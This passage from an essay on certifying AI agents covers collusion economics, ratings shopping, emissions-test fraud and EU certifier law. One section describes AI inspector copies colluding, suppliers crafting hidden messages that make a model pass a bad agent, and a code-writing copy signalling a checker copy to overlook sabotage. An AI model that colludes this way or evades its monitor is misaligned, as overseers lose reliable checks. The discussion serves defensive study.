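The purchasing agent can then count attestations the way a careful PGP user counts paths. Suppose certifiers A and B have the same owner, B and C used the same laboratory's report, and D and E have no links to anyone. The agent should count the five signatures as four, because B's adds nothing to A's and C's. Anyone who controlled both the owner and the laboratory would control all three attestations.

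Certifiers can lie about all this, but a signed lie gives the manufacturer grounds to drop the certifier, and some answers are easy to check against company registers and lists of licences. DeepDelver reports finding one draft with the cover of another audit firm, Accorian, and Accorp's licence number inside. It was only a draft and doesn't show what Accorian did with it, but software could check every attestation for that kind of mismatch.

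Some of these links matter more than others. A platform that refers customers to a certifier may never touch the evidence, but a certifier that gets 80% of its income from that platform will hesitate to fail the platform's customers. (The next section covers certifiers that become lenient to win business.) A shared cloud provider is probably harmless unless it can alter the logs.

### What it costs to corrupt a panel

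Unlike the problems described so far, collusion requires a secret agreement, so a relying party has to consider what that agreement would cost.

Suppose a false certificate is worth 100 to the supplier. A certifier that lies has a 10% chance of being caught and would then lose 300, so its expected penalty is 30 and it won't lie for less. If the rule requires three certifiers, the supplier pays 3 × 30 = 90 and gains 10. If it requires four, the supplier would pay 120 and lose 20, so it won't try.

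Adding certifiers is an expensive way to protect valuable deals. With an expected penalty of 30 per certifier, a certificate worth 500 would require 17 of them. Raising the penalty may be cheaper. At 34 each, three certifiers would face a combined expected penalty of 102, which is enough for the original example.

If one owner controls all four certifiers and would suffer only a single penalty, the supplier can bribe the whole panel for 30 and gain 70. A relying party could prevent this by requiring each certifier to put up its own deposit, since the owner would then risk losing four deposits and demand 120. Shared evidence can make bribery just as cheap. If one platform writes the draft and four honest but careless firms sign it, the supplier needs to bribe only the platform.

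Separate owners, however, can make a conspiracy cost more than the sum of what each certifier would cost alone. Suppose each of three certifiers has an independent 10% chance of being caught, and exposing one exposes them all. The chance that at least one is caught is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, so each faces an expected penalty of 81. Conspiring with all three then costs 244 instead of 90. Conspiring with even two would cost 114, more than the certificate is worth.

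### Paying one auditor to expose another

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma Model of Collusion Deterrence* (1996), Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée study how to use a second auditor against collusion when that auditor might also be corrupt. They propose rewarding an auditor for exposing a colleague, so that each has to worry about what the other will do.

Suppose a supplier offers certifiers A and B 40 each to pass a bad agent, and the relying party pays 50 to a certifier that reports a fault the other has hidden. If both lie, each keeps 40 and faces the expected penalty of 30. If only one lies, it is certain to be caught and loses 300.

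| | B lies | B reports the fault |
|---|---|---|
| **A lies** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A loses 260, B gets 50 |
| **A reports the fault** | A gets 50, B loses 260 | Both get 0 |

Whatever B does, A is better off reporting the fault, and the same is true for B. To change that, the supplier would have to offer each of them at least 80, a total of 160 for a certificate worth 100. Without the reward, it would have needed only 60.

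The relying party doesn't have to pay for two inspections every time, as long as A can't tell when B will be called in. If there is a 20% chance of a later inspection that catches 90% of bad agents, that chance alone gives A an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.9 × 300 = 54 for lying.

But the scheme has to distinguish bribery from honest mistakes. If two honest certifiers each independently miss 10% of bad agents, they will disagree about 18% of them, and each time one would lose 300 for an honest mistake. Heavy penalties therefore need evidence of a bribe, such as a payment or a deleted test result. Certifiers that meet often can also retaliate against a colleague who exposes them.

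The scheme fails if A and B have the same owner. That owner gets 20 if both lie, but collects 50 and loses 260 if one exposes the other, so neither will do that.

### Splitting what each certifier knows

In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort model a government that can split information about a firm between two regulators. A single regulator that learns everything about the firm knows how much its silence is worth to the firm and can bargain for a share. When there are two, each knows only part of what the firm is hiding and has to guess what the other has found. That makes corrupt bargains harder to strike and makes it cheaper for the government to keep the regulators honest.

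A similar arrangement could work for the manufacturer's drawings. One certifier could examine what the supplier's agent stores, and another what it sends over the network. Suppose the agent stores copies of the drawings and sends them elsewhere, and the network certifier reports the sending 80% of the time. A bribe to the storage certifier would secure the certificate only one time in five. Since the certificate is worth 100 to the supplier, the bribe is worth at most 20, less than the 30 that the storage certifier would demand.

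This advantage disappears if the two certifiers share information and negotiate jointly. Splitting the inspection can also leave gaps that nobody feels responsible for, as with the teams of AI agents. A manufacturer that fears both mistakes and bribery could have each certifier inspect the whole agent, but give each some tests that the other doesn't know about.

### Rewarding reports that predict each other

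To expose a lie, somebody usually has to find out the truth, and with leaked drawings that may never happen. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005) as a way to reward honest reports without knowing the right answer. The method pays each reviewer according to how well its report predicts another reviewer's.

Suppose 10% of agents are bad, and each certifier's inspection gives the wrong result 10% of the time, for good and bad agents alike. If A finds a fault, there is a 50% chance that B will find one too. If A finds none, the chance that B will is only 11%. The relying party therefore treats A's report as a forecast of B's, either 50% or 11%, and scores it:

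score = 100 × (1 − (forecast − result)²)

The result is 1 if B reports a fault and 0 if it doesn't. If A has found a fault and B is honest, A earns an average of 75 by reporting it and 60 by hiding it, so A should report it. The relying party needs to know roughly how common bad agents are and how accurate the certifiers are, but it doesn't need to find out whether this agent was bad.

A and B can do better by coordinating. If both always report "no fault", each scores 99, compared with an average of 87 when both are honest. They could skip the inspections, collect more money and save the cost of the work, even if no supplier offered a bribe.

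*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh, describes a method that rewards agreement about the same item but subtracts the agreement that would appear between reports on different items. Two certifiers that always report "no fault" agree 100% of the time whether they report on the same agent or different ones, so they earn nothing. Two honest certifiers agree about 82% of the time on the same agent and 70% on different agents, so they earn a reward based on the 12-point difference.

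Certifiers can still defeat this scoring method by coordinating. If A and B secretly agree to fail every agent with an odd registration number, they agree 100% of the time on the same agent and about 50% of the time on different ones. The difference is about 50 points, four times what honest work scores. Certifiers can coordinate on anything both can easily see, such as a line in a shared draft.

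Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) that when reviewers have such easily observed signals, adding peer prediction to occasional checks against the truth can make matters worse. Keeping reviewers honest may take fewer checks if their pay depends on the checks alone. This is another argument for secretly planting agents with known faults that a certifier can't find from an odd registration number.

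### Do AI inspectors collude more easily?

A human conspiracy needs someone to propose it, and each person approached can refuse or go to the police. Two copies of an AI model may reach the same decision without communicating, because they run on the same weights and read the same material. If there is no agreement, this is correlated error rather than collusion, but it harms the relying party just as much.

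Certifiers that use copies of the same model are also easier to manipulate. A supplier that can buy access to the model could privately test thousands of messages until it found one that made the model pass a bad agent. It could then hide that message in its agent's files for every certifier that uses the model. Finding the message would take no more effort for ten certifiers than for one, much like bribing their common owner.

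A reward for exposing others may fail too. The table of payoffs assumes that A can change its choice while B's stays the same. If A and B are copies in identical situations, A might reason that B will do whatever A does. Either both would then lie and get 10, or both would report the fault and get 0, so both lie. This argument only works if the inspectors care about the payoffs and think about each other this way. An inspector that doesn't care about money might still want to protect agents built on the same model, and fines on the certifier would do little to deter it.

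Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues considered a related problem in *AI Control* (2023), where one copy of a model writes code and another checks it for sabotage. The writer could hide a signal in sabotaged code, and the checker could deliberately ignore any code with that signal. Their defences include removing places where the writer could hide a signal, and giving the checker sabotaged code whose origin the researchers know, to see whether it flags it.

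Keeping inspectors on separate computers doesn't rule out ordinary communication either. In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with each other.

AI inspectors do have a big advantage over human ones, because a certifier can test them with thousands of fake bribes. It can restore an inspector to the same state each time, change one detail of the offer and record everything the inspector reads and writes. If an inspector refused all 1,000 randomly chosen offers, the certifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of offers of that kind would work. It would know much less about how the inspector would respond to a message that a supplier had spent months perfecting. The certifier's own staff could still take a bribe and tell the inspector what to overlook, so the relying party would need to see the inspector's instructions as well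 as its test results.

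## Credit ratings and vehicle emissions tests: certifiers that compete for customers

A supplier that can choose its certifier can get a favourable result without bribery. It can apply to several certifiers and show only the favourable results, or use whichever is easiest to please. Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, have worked under this arrangement for half a century, as have the garages that test cars' emissions in much of the United States. Researchers have a lot of data on both.

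According to Becker and Milbourn's *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging borrowers in the early 1970s, as cheap photocopying spread. Investors could get copies of ratings from each other instead of buying them. An attestation is even easier to copy, so certifiers of AI agents will probably have to charge the agents' suppliers.

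### Shopping among honest certifiers

Suppose a bad agent passes each certifier's inspection 10% of the time, and the certifiers err independently. If the manufacturer appoints two certifiers and both must approve, the bad agent gets in 1% of the time. Now let the agent's owner apply to ten certifiers and show the manufacturer any two passes. The owner fails only with no passes or exactly one:

- No passes: 0.9¹⁰ = 34.9%
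- Exactly one pass: 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 38.7%

The owner therefore succeeds the other 26.4% of the time, and with 20 certifiers to try, 61% of the time. Nobody has lied, and each certifier still wrongly passes only 10% of bad agents, so testing the certifiers with planted agents would reveal nothing unusual.

Independence among certifiers is useful in a panel that the manufacturer picks, but here it helps the owner who shops around. If all ten certifiers ran the same test and always agreed, asking all ten would give the owner the same 10% chance of success as asking one.

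Fees limit shopping to some extent. A bad agent needs 20 inspections on average to collect two passes, while a good one that passes 95% of the time needs about 2.1. At $5,000 per inspection, the bad agent's supplier would pay $100,000 on average and the good agent's supplier about $10,500. Few suppliers would spend that much to sell printer paper with a bad agent, but AI inspectors could make inspections much cheaper.

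In Skreta and Veldkamp's model in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, each agency's rating is right on average, but published ratings are too high because sellers see several ratings and disclose only the best before auctioning an asset. Suppose an asset is worth 100 and each agency rates it at either 90 or 110 with equal probability. The higher of two ratings is 110 three times out of four, so the rating that buyers see averages 105. With four agencies, it averages 108.75. If the asset were simple and the ratings were always 99 or 101, the higher of two ratings would average only 100.5.

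In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, ratings become inflated when the securities being rated become more complex. Borrowers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, so that practice alone could not explain why ratings had become inflated only in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks were selling complicated new securities. More competition among agencies makes the bias worse in the model. Having investors commission the ratings would reduce the bias, but could also cause the market for information to collapse, presumably because each investor would wait for somebody else to pay.

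The bias does harm only if buyers fail to correct for it. A buyer who knew that the seller had consulted four agencies could subtract 8.75. But a manufacturer that sees two attestations can't tell whether the supplier asked for two or ten. An agent's behaviour is also about as complex as anything a certifier has ever graded, so honest certifiers will often disagree about it.

### Catering

A certifier can also lower its own standards to win business, which economists call catering. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) modelled a market in which agencies can understate risk to attract customers, issuers buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. Competition can make this market less efficient. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that agencies are more prone to inflate ratings when more investors take ratings at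 face value, or when the agencies expect to lose less from damaging their reputations.

When issuers can shop around for ratings, agencies come under pressure to give them the ratings they want. Eric Kolchinsky, who had managed a ratings team at Moody's, told the American inquiry into the financial crisis about the one particularly questionable deal he had been able to turn down. The banker hired another agency and got the two top ratings the deal needed. After a few such cases, a manager might reasonably doubt that refusing achieved anything.

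When certifiers relax their standards to win customers, each certifier's own error rate rises, so submitting test agents with known flaws would expose the problem. Publishing every application would not expose it, because a supplier that goes straight to a lenient certifier has no failed applications to hide.

### What happened when Fitch grew

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the rating of American companies' debt. Then a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded, partly by buying competitors. Its share of bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water, truck and pipeline transport.

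Becker and Milbourn used these differences to study how Moody's and S&P responded. They looked at 19,630 firm ratings from 1995 to 2006, controlling for industry and year. Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, the average firm's rating was 0.19 steps higher, as if about one firm in five had moved up a step, say from A− to A. When they also controlled for each firm's identity and accounts, the effect fell to about one firm in nine and was only weakly significant. For individual bonds, it was about one in 17.

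The ratings also became less informative. Firms that S&P graded as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it graded as safe investments where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large share. Those figures come from one version of the analysis, but the ratings also tracked the bonds' market yields less closely where Fitch's share was large.

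Shopping probably doesn't explain the higher ratings, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all publicly issued American corporate bonds whether or not the borrower pays, so a company can't hide a bad rating by either agency. Becker and Milbourn think that competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, which weakened its incentive to protect that reputation.

But Fitch wasn't assigned to industries at random, so a change within an industry might have both attracted Fitch and raised ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested several possible causes, including profits and growth in borrowing, and found no sign that these drove Fitch's share. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dealt with unobserved industry effects differently and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The Fitch evidence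 alone therefore can't settle whether competition inflates ratings.

In 2007 the American financial regulator officially recognised two Japanese agencies, JCR and R&I, and S&P lost market share in Japan. S&P's ratings of Japanese firms then rose compared with its ratings of firms elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific region, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rating Agencies’ Market Power Affects Credit Rating Standards* (2022). This is cleaner evidence of catering to customers, because the added competition came from a regulator's decision rather than from a booming industry attracting new agencies. The same research found that agencies with more market power missed fewer defaults.

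The effect of competition may also depend on who the competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after the smaller agency DBRS did, even though DBRS itself seems to have been fairly lenient.

### Two top ratings, worse results

Before the financial crisis, rating structured debt was the most profitable new business for rating agencies. One kind, the collateralised debt obligation (CDO), pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the income in slices called tranches. Holders of the top tranche are paid first, so it can earn AAA, the highest rating, even if much of the debt in the pool is risky.

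*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) examined 2,790 collateralized debt obligations issued from 1997 to 2007, with $1.8 trillion of AAA tranches. Both Moody's and S&P had rated about 85% of this AAA debt. Among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, they agreed on 96% by value. Investors accepted about 0.04 percentage points less interest in return for a second rating. On a typical deal, this was worth $1.5 million to the seller, roughly three times an agency's fee.

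The investors were wrong, because CDOs rated by only one of the two agencies did better than CDOs rated by both. Their odds of an event of default, such as a missed interest payment, were 28% of the odds for CDOs with both ratings, or 37% after controlling for the interest rate that investors had demanded. If sellers had been shopping among honest agencies, CDOs with a lone AAA should have done worse, since the other agency would probably have refused to give one.

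Griffin and colleagues could also see the assumptions behind the ratings of 716 CDOs. The agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying debts were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how strongly those defaults were correlated differed by 57%. The two sets of assumptions would have produced AAA tranches that differed in size by about 10% if run through the same model, yet both agencies approved the same tranche.

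The agencies reached agreement by adjusting their models' results. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA debt than S&P's did, S&P typically approved about 7% more than its own model supported. When S&P's assumptions were 10% more generous, Moody's adjusted upwards by about 3.5%. The agencies could do this without talking to each other, because the banker who had hired them both could tell one what the other was prepared to accept.

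CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more downgrades, which suggests that the adjustments were not generally legitimate corrections for something the model left out. S&P also later cut its rating further where it had originally considered the debts riskier than Moody's had, so the original disagreement was informative even though the matching AAA ratings had concealed it.

Some evidence points the other way. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), by Benmelech and Dlugosz, found that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, as we would expect if issuers shopped for ratings. Griffin and colleagues respond that this study looked at the securities inside CDOs instead of the CDOs' tranches, and that its data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. Their own comparison also has a weakness, because only 11% of their CDOs were rated by just one of the two agencies.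 Owlett (2016), a student thesis that repeated the work with post-crisis data, found that CDOs with two ratings now did better. The crisis might have led the agencies to stop matching each other, but a student thesis is weak evidence for that.

A manufacturer that received two attestations would have the same problem as the CDO investors. It should therefore ask each certifier for the verdict, the raw test results and any adjustments made to them. Griffin and colleagues recommend much the same for ratings, along with disclosure of the fees.

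### The garages of New York

In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete by charging less. A driver mostly wants to pass, and a garage mostly wants the driver's repair business, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year. Drivers whose cars fail are 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

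Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. They counted each facility's competitors within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and controlled for the neighbourhood and for the car's make, model, age and mileage. Each additional competitor raised the chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 93% of cars pass anyway, this means that about one in every 80 cars that would have failed passed instead.

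Some facilities, such as those run by police departments and universities, test only their own organisation's vehicles and have no customers to lose. Bennett and colleagues found that pass rates at these facilities didn't rise when there were more garages nearby. This is good evidence against the alternative explanation that dense neighbourhoods have better mechanics because they learn from each other.

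A difference in the test rules for older and newer cars also suggests that competition encourages cheating. A mechanic can cheat by erasing the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but this leaves some of the computer's self-checks incomplete until the car has been driven for a while. The test allowed two incomplete checks for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one for newer cars, which made cheating easier with the older cars. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of older cars by 0.25 percentage points and that of newer cars by almost nothing. Cheating would explain such a sharp break at model year 2001, whereas mechanics' skill wouldn't produce one.

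New garages responded most strongly to competition. With no competitors nearby, their pass rate was slightly lower than that of established garages, but each competitor raised it by 0.22 points more. By these estimates, new garages with five or more competitors nearby were more lenient than established garages with the same number. Competition had no clear effect on results for luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to try another garage after a failure.

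Still, the presence of one more garage nearby explains only a small part of the fraud. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that inspectors fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail. Comparing streets with more and fewer garages can't show how much of this fraud would disappear if drivers had no choice of garage. Comparing states probably could, because they organise testing differently. *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, by Pierce and Snyder, surveyed state websites and found that 27 states used many private firms, 11 ran the test sites themselves and one licensed a private monopoly.

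The finding about older cars is the most useful one for certifiers of AI agents. Competition made inspectors more lenient where they had room to cheat, but had little effect where the test was harder to manipulate. A certifier that had to publish the agent's responses to a fixed set of prompts would have less room to be generous than one that only had to publish an opinion.

### When competition makes certifiers stricter

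For a long time, A.M. Best was the only agency that rated American insurance companies. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) studied S&P's entry into this market in *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market*. S&P applied stricter standards than A.M. Best, and the insurers that sought its rating were better than the average insurer with the same A.M. Best grade.

A company may pay for a rating from a stricter agency to show that it is safer than its current grade suggests. Suppose one A.M. Best grade covers insurers whose chance of failure ranges from 1% to 3%, and customers treat them all as 2%. An insurer at 1% looks riskier than it is, so it would gladly pay for a rating that an insurer at 3% couldn't get. This works only if customers know which agency is stricter and reward the companies it approves. It also helps if the existing agency's grades are broad, as Doherty and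 colleagues expect of a monopolist. Becker and Milbourn point out that S&P entered a market with one existing agency, whereas Fitch entered a market with two. The insurance result also depends on a particular model of what each insurer's rating should have been.

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) explains why a monopolist certifier may use broad grades. Suppose three suppliers are worth 90, 60 and 30 to a buyer who can't tell them apart, and the only certifier gives the same seal to anyone worth at least 30. All three get the seal, so buyers will pay the average value, 60, for any supplier that has it. They would assume that a supplier without the seal was the worst kind and offer 30. Each supplier will therefore pay up to 30 for the seal, even though it doesn't help buyers tell the suppliers apart.

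If a competitor offers a certificate that identifies the best supplier, that supplier will switch, because it can then charge 90 instead of 60. The two left with the old seal are worth 45 on average, so the middle one has a reason to switch too, and buyers end up knowing what each supplier is worth. Lizzeri shows that competition can lead to full disclosure in this way. But the model assumes that certifiers follow the disclosure rules they announce, that buyers understand those rules, and that each supplier's quality is fixed. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that a seal that tells buyers nothing gives suppliers no reason to bribe the certifier, but also no reason to improve.

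Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, drops the assumption that certifiers are honest and comes out in favour of monopoly. If only future profits keep a certifier honest, honesty requires high prices, possibly higher than an ordinary monopolist would charge. Suppose a false attestation is worth $50,000 to a supplier, has a 5% chance of coming to light, and would put the certifier out of business if it did. Each honest attestation earns the certifier $500 above its costs. If it discounts future profits at 10% a year, then:

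| Customers per year | Value of future profits | Expected loss from one lie |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $500,000 | $25,000 |
| 400 | $2,000,000 | $100,000 |

A $50,000 bribe would persuade the small certifier to lie, but not the large one. If four small certifiers split the same 400 customers, each would need to earn more than $1,000 per attestation to be as trustworthy as the large one. For this reason, Strausz describes honest certification as a natural monopoly and expects price competition to leave only one certifier.

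The argument is sound but incomplete. A large certifier also meets more suppliers who want to bribe it and, as with a deposit, it can lose its future profits only once. The certifier in the table would gain more than it lost by taking 33 bribes in the same year. A monopoly also has every other weakness of relying on a sole certifier.

Competition doesn't always lead to misconduct, even among many small firms. In Thanassoulis's (2023) model in *Competition and Misconduct*, such markets are safe if firms respond to new competitors by specialising, or if the misconduct is a kind people feel strongly about. A certifier that specialises in how agents store documents faces less competition from one that specialises in payments. Private certifiers can also be stricter than the state. Basten and Kartasheva (2025) found in *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?* that A.M. Best judged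 insurers' exposure to natural disasters more adequately than American regulators' capital rules did.

Becker and Milbourn contrast rating agencies with stock analysts, among whom other researchers found that competition had good effects. Investors, who use the analysts' work, pay for it indirectly, and short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong. Companies pay for their own ratings, and many bonds get their first rating ten or twenty years before they mature, so errors can take much longer to show. Certifiers of AI agents look much more like rating agencies on both counts, since the supplier will usually pay and a leak of drawings may never be discovered.

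That could change if manufacturers measured how strict each certifier was, perhaps with planted agents, and published the results. A supplier with a good agent would then have a reason to choose the strictest certifier, as the better insurers did. Without such a measure, a strict certifier can't prove its strictness, and its customers pay more for a certificate that looks like everyone else's.

### Three ratings and a tiebreaker

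Bond markets also combine ratings the way a k-of-n rule combines attestations. Many investors are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, those rated BBB− or better. Lehman Brothers published an index that sorted bonds into investment grade and junk. Until July 2005, the index used the lower of the ratings from Moody's and S&P, so a bond needed an investment-grade rating from both agencies to qualify. The index then added Fitch and used the middle of the three ratings, which made it a 2-of-3 rule.

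For the certifiers in the earlier examples, requiring two approvals out of three instead of two out of two raises the share of bad agents accepted from 1% to 2.8%, but cuts the share of good ones refused from 9.75% to 0.7%. The third certifier affects the result only when the first two disagree, which happens with 18% of bad agents.

A borrower has most reason to pay for a third rating when the first two disagree. Becker and Milbourn found that bonds with a Fitch rating had slightly lower ratings from the other two agencies, which suggests that companies went to Fitch when they were unhappy with their existing ratings. They also found that Fitch rated the same bonds 0.2 steps higher on average. A lenient tiebreaker can undo the benefit of the panel. If the third certifier passes half of all bad agents, it lets in half of the 18% on which the other two disagree. Adding the 1% that fool both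 of the others, the panel passes 10% of bad agents, the same share as a single careful certifier.

Dion Bongaerts, Martijn Cremers and William Goetzmann studied this role in *Tiebreaker*, using data on corporate bonds from 2002 to 2008. Becker and Milbourn, who used a 2010 version, say the three rejected shopping as the explanation for Fitch's higher ratings. Investors didn't accept less interest when Fitch added a higher rating, and Fitch's ratings weren't higher at the boundary between investment grade and junk, where shoppers would need them most. Griffin and colleagues cite the 2012 published version for some evidence of shopping near that boundary. Either way, the evidence for shopping in corporate bonds is weak, which makes sense because Moody's and S&P publish ratings in this market whether or not the borrower wants them.

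The European Union went further with a regulation, adopted in 2013, that requires anyone who seeks a rating for a securitisation, a category that includes most CDOs, to appoint at least two agencies to rate it independently. The agencies may not belong to the same group, control each other or share board members. Issuers must also consider appointing at least one agency with no more than a tenth of the market.

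These ownership rules improve on Project NANDA's two-audit rule, which doesn't restrict ownership. But the issuer still chooses both agencies. If it can sound out ten before appointing two, the 26.4% calculation applies, and the law only sets how many passes it needs. Encouraging issuers to use small agencies may even add to the pressure to be lenient, if those agencies behave like New York's new garages.

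The regulation's effect is hard to isolate because regulators tightened other rules at around the same time and investors had become warier of such debt. The American experience before 2008 is not encouraging. About 85% of AAA CDO debt had ratings from both Moody's and S&P, though no law required two, and that debt did worse than the rest. The study of government ratings is a little more encouraging, since it found that regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to gain market share. This suggests that supervising the certifiers may matter more than how many there are.

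### Taking away the choice

Certifiers could stop most shopping by registering every application before anyone knows the result. An application without a published result would then count as a failure. This would make a large difference to how a relying party should read two passes. With the usual error rates:

| Passes shown | Applications registered | What the record suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 90 times as likely for a good agent as for a bad one |
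| 2 | 3 | 5 times as likely for a good agent |
| 2 | 4 | 3.6 times as likely for a bad agent |

The manufacturer can't tell these cases apart if it sees only the two passes. Before the US passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis, a bank that disliked a rating could pay a small fee to end the contract and keep the result secret. The act called for disclosure of rating requests. Theoretical work by Sangiorgi and Spatt, cited by Griffin and colleagues, found that disclosure would make pure shopping harmless, because investors could work out an asset's value from the number of ratings requested and granted.

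A register works only if it covers a supplier's first contact with a certifier. Banks could get an idea of a rating before they formally asked for one, and Owlett suspects that they still shopped for ratings this way after the crisis. Suppliers of agents could do the same, including under ERC-8004, so a certifier should have to register an application before it gives any hint of the outcome. A supplier could also change its agent slightly after each failure and register it as a new one. The register should therefore list the supplier's earlier applications alongside each new one, and a relying party would have to judge whether the supplier had fixed the fault or merely tried again.

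Registration does nothing about catering, but having someone other than the owner assign the certifiers helps with both problems. Suppose an agent must pass two of ten certifiers, and two of the ten pass everyone while the other eight pass 10% of bad agents. An owner who can choose will pick the two lenient certifiers and get a bad agent through every time. If a lottery picks the two, the bad agent gets through 6.4% of the time. Certifiers also gain no customers by being lenient, so the stricter ones have no reason to lower their standards.

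The US Securities and Exchange Commission published a study of assigned credit ratings in December 2012, and Griffin and colleagues reported that some observers expected little reform to follow. Assignment has a drawback. Strict certifiers can no longer attract the better suppliers, as S&P attracted the better insurers, so a certifier that is sure of its share of the work has little reason to do it well. Whoever runs the lottery would have to test the certifiers with planted agents and remove the bad ones. It would also have to stop suppliers from withdrawing when they dislike the draw, because they could otherwise keep drawing until they got the certifier they wanted.

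## Licensed certifiers: European notified bodies and American AI verification organisations

Governments often license several private certifiers and let the company under inspection pick one and pay it. They seldom use a lottery, which would take that choice away from the company. The EU has let makers of medical devices choose among licensed certifiers since the 1990s and has now adopted the same design for AI. American legislators have proposed a version for the companies that build the most powerful AI models.

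Licensing can keep out certifiers that are incompetent or owned by the company they inspect. It doesn't provide a second opinion, because each company still has a single certifier. In Europe, a certificate from any licensed body is valid in every member state. A patient in Portugal therefore depends on whichever body the device's manufacturer picked, much as a visitor to a website depends on whichever authority signed its certificate.

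### PIP's breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made breast implants. European law required it to have a notified body, a private certifier approved by a national government, and it chose TÜV Rheinland of Germany. TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's quality system and the design file for the implants. But for years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone specified in the file. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

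According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between November 1998 and January 2008, always by appointment. In that time it never looked at the business records or had an implant tested. Staff hid the industrial silicone before the visits. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed and sued TÜV Rheinland, argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

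The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records unless it had evidence that something was wrong. Schmitt lost her case in Germany. French judges disagreed for years, and in 2021 the Paris court of appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The company has always maintained, correctly, that PIP deceived it too, but detecting deception is a large part of what people expect from a certifier.

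A second notified body would probably have missed the fraud too if it had announced its visits in advance and read the file PIP gave it. A laboratory that bought an implant from a hospital and analysed the gel would have had a much better chance of detecting the fraud, because PIP didn't control that evidence. Similarly, a certifier of AI agents could pose as an ordinary customer, send the supplier's agent realistic drawings with a hidden mark, and watch for copies elsewhere.

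### What Europe changed

The EU's medical device regulation of 2017, which took effect in 2021, requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test a sample of devices when they do. As a general rule, a lead auditor may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

Governments re-examined the notified bodies too. Europe had about 80 for medical devices in the early 2010s, but only about 20 held the new licence when the regulation took effect. There weren't enough to recertify every older device in time, and in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates. The remaining bodies are probably better on average, but there are fewer to disagree with each other.

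The regulation also restricts certifier shopping. A manufacturer may choose its notified body but may not apply to two at once for the same assessment. If the manufacturer withdraws before the decision, the notified body must tell the other notified bodies. A manufacturer that then applies elsewhere must disclose any earlier withdrawal or refusal.

That disclosure matters because the second notified body can allow for an earlier refusal only if it knows about it. If 10% of products are bad and notified bodies have the same error rates as the certifiers in the earlier examples, a product that passes at the first attempt has about a 1.2% chance of being bad. If one body refuses a product and another then passes it, the chance is about 17%.

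### The cost of a single application

A ban on parallel applications stops dishonest manufacturers from shopping for a lenient certifier, but it also stops honest ones from getting a second certificate. If a bad product has a 10% chance of passing the one inspection the law allows, then with two independent inspections it would get through 19% of the time when either approval was enough, but only 1% of the time when both were required.

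Lawmakers could get the benefit without the harm by having someone other than the manufacturer order the second inspection and by making both results count. Few manufacturers would volunteer for that, because a second inspection can only lose them a certificate they would otherwise have received.

The EU already does something like this for a few products. For many of the riskiest implants, the notified body has to send its assessment of the clinical evidence to a panel of outside experts. The notified body can reject the panel's advice but has to explain why. The panel reviews documents, though, so it would not have noticed what PIP was putting in its implants.

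### Europe's AI Act

The AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or form part of a medical device. Where a system needs an outside assessment, the European Commission's *Annex VII* gives the procedure. The company that provides the system applies to a notified body of its choice, once for its quality system and once for the system's technical documentation. In each application, the company must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with any other notified body.

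Read literally, the declaration covers past applications as well as pending ones, so a company could not resubmit an application that another body had refused. But it could make a small change and argue that the application was no longer the same. The annex doesn't require the company to list earlier refusals or withdrawals. The Act separately requires notified bodies to tell each other about the certificates they refuse, but this doesn't cover applications that companies withdraw because they expect a refusal.

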